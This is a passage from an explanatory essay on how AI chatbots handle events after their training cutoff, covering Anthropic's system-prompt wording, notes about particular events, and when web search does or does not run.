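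The November 2026 prompt for Claude Opus 5, whose cutoff is the end of May 2026, is narrower. Anthropic tells the model to neither confirm nor deny claims about later events that "it can't verify without search". Comparing two dates doesn't require a search, so this wording allows the model to say that an event hasn't happened yet. Anthropic may have changed the wording only to shorten the prompt, since the rest of the passage is shorter too.

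Another small change in wording helps with pending events. The Haiku prompt describes what to do about events that "occurred" after the cutoff. The prompts for Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, in Anthropic's *System Prompts* (2026), refer to events that "occurred or might have occurred", which leaves open whether the event took place.

These prompts show what Anthropic wants its models to do, but not how often they do it. Claude Sonnet 4.5's reply about 2027 shows that a model can state the correct date and still begin with the wrong answer.

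A stated cutoff is most useful when plans change. When France called a snap parliamentary election in the summer of 2024, Anthropic's model couldn't give correct information about the new timing because its training data ended in April (Anthropic, 2024). The election had not been due until 2027, so a model given the current date and the old schedule could have calculated that the vote was three years away. Anthropic responded by stating the cutoff more clearly in the system prompt and on the screen that users see. The cutoff gave users a reason to doubt the old schedule, which the current date alone would not have done.

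### Notes about particular events

A developer can also write the outcome of an event into the prompt. The prompt for Claude Haiku 4.5 states that Donald Trump defeated Kamala Harris in the 2024 U.S. presidential election and took office on 20 January 2025. It tells the model to mention this only when relevant.

Both events fall before the model's cutoff, so its training data should already include the information in the note. The developer probably added the note because older text, in which someone else is president, still outweighs recent text in that data. The published prompts for Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 don't include the election result. These models have later cutoffs, so their training data should contain much more text written after the election.

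Another note, in the prompts for Haiku 4.5 and Opus 5, does cover events after the cutoff. Anthropic released two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. Three days later it suspended access to both because of U.S. export controls, and it restored access on 1 July. The note gives these dates and says that the model knows about the events "only from this notice". It tells the model to confirm what happened and says that it "doesn't deny the suspension happened". The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted the note in August and said it was meant to prevent incorrect answers about the export controls. The wording suggests that Anthropic had either seen its models deny the suspension or expected them to.

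The notice also instructs the model to check for newer information when it can search. This matters because a note can go out of date, as training data does, and a model can misread it. When Tom's Guide asked for the newest flagship Claude model in autumn 2026, ChatGPT correctly named Claude Fable 5.1. Claude named the older Opus 5 and grouped Fable 5.1 with models that only "a small number of trusted organizations" could use. Anthropic's published prompts use almost the same phrase about an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, so Claude may have been relying on a note in its prompt, even though web search was on.

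Such notes can work well for a few events that many users are likely to ask about, but they can't cover all the world's news. Someone also has to write each one after the event, so no developer could have had a note ready on the morning of Maduro's capture.

### When web search runs, and when it doesn't

Web search can supply results that are in neither the training data nor the prompt. In an April 2026 update on its election safeguards, Anthropic presents search as a way to give users information from after Claude's cutoff. When users ask about voting, the app also shows a banner that points them to an outside source, which is TurboVote for the U.S. midterm elections. Users can follow the banner even if the model's reply is out of date.

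Search helps only if the chatbot uses it. Columbia Journalism Review explains that each search takes time and computing power, so automated systems decide which questions need one. Companies don't disclose how these systems work. A Perplexity spokesperson told *Wired* that the company's system had flagged the question about Maduro as "likely fraud". The Tow Center infers that the question received less computing power and so may have been answered from old data. Levante-EMV suggests that, to save time, chatbots are also more likely to skip the search for people on a free plan.

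*Wired* described the wrong answers as expected behaviour for models with a knowledge cutoff, but the Tow Center calls them a product defect because the companies advertise search as the way their products stay current. The Tow Center has the better argument. The cutoff explains why the model lacked the news, but the companies had added search to fill that gap, and users couldn't see that it hadn't run.

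As Tom's Guide points out, a model that decides for itself when to search has to detect when a search is needed, and nothing in old training data marks a fact as out of date. In a model trained in 2024, "Maduro is the president of Venezuela" is as settled as any other fact about a head of government. It would be safer to put today's date and the training cutoff in the prompt and have the chatbot search whenever the answer might have changed between the two. This would make many replies slower and more expensive, since most questions about people in office would trigger a search.

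A successful search doesn't always lead a chatbot to the right answer about a pending event. The Turkish system had news from the previous two weeks and still announced a winner, and Google's AI Overview listed several sources for its answer that 2027 was two years away. A search for the World Cup winner on 15 January 2026 would have found the date of the final, but the chatbot would still have had to compare it with the current date.
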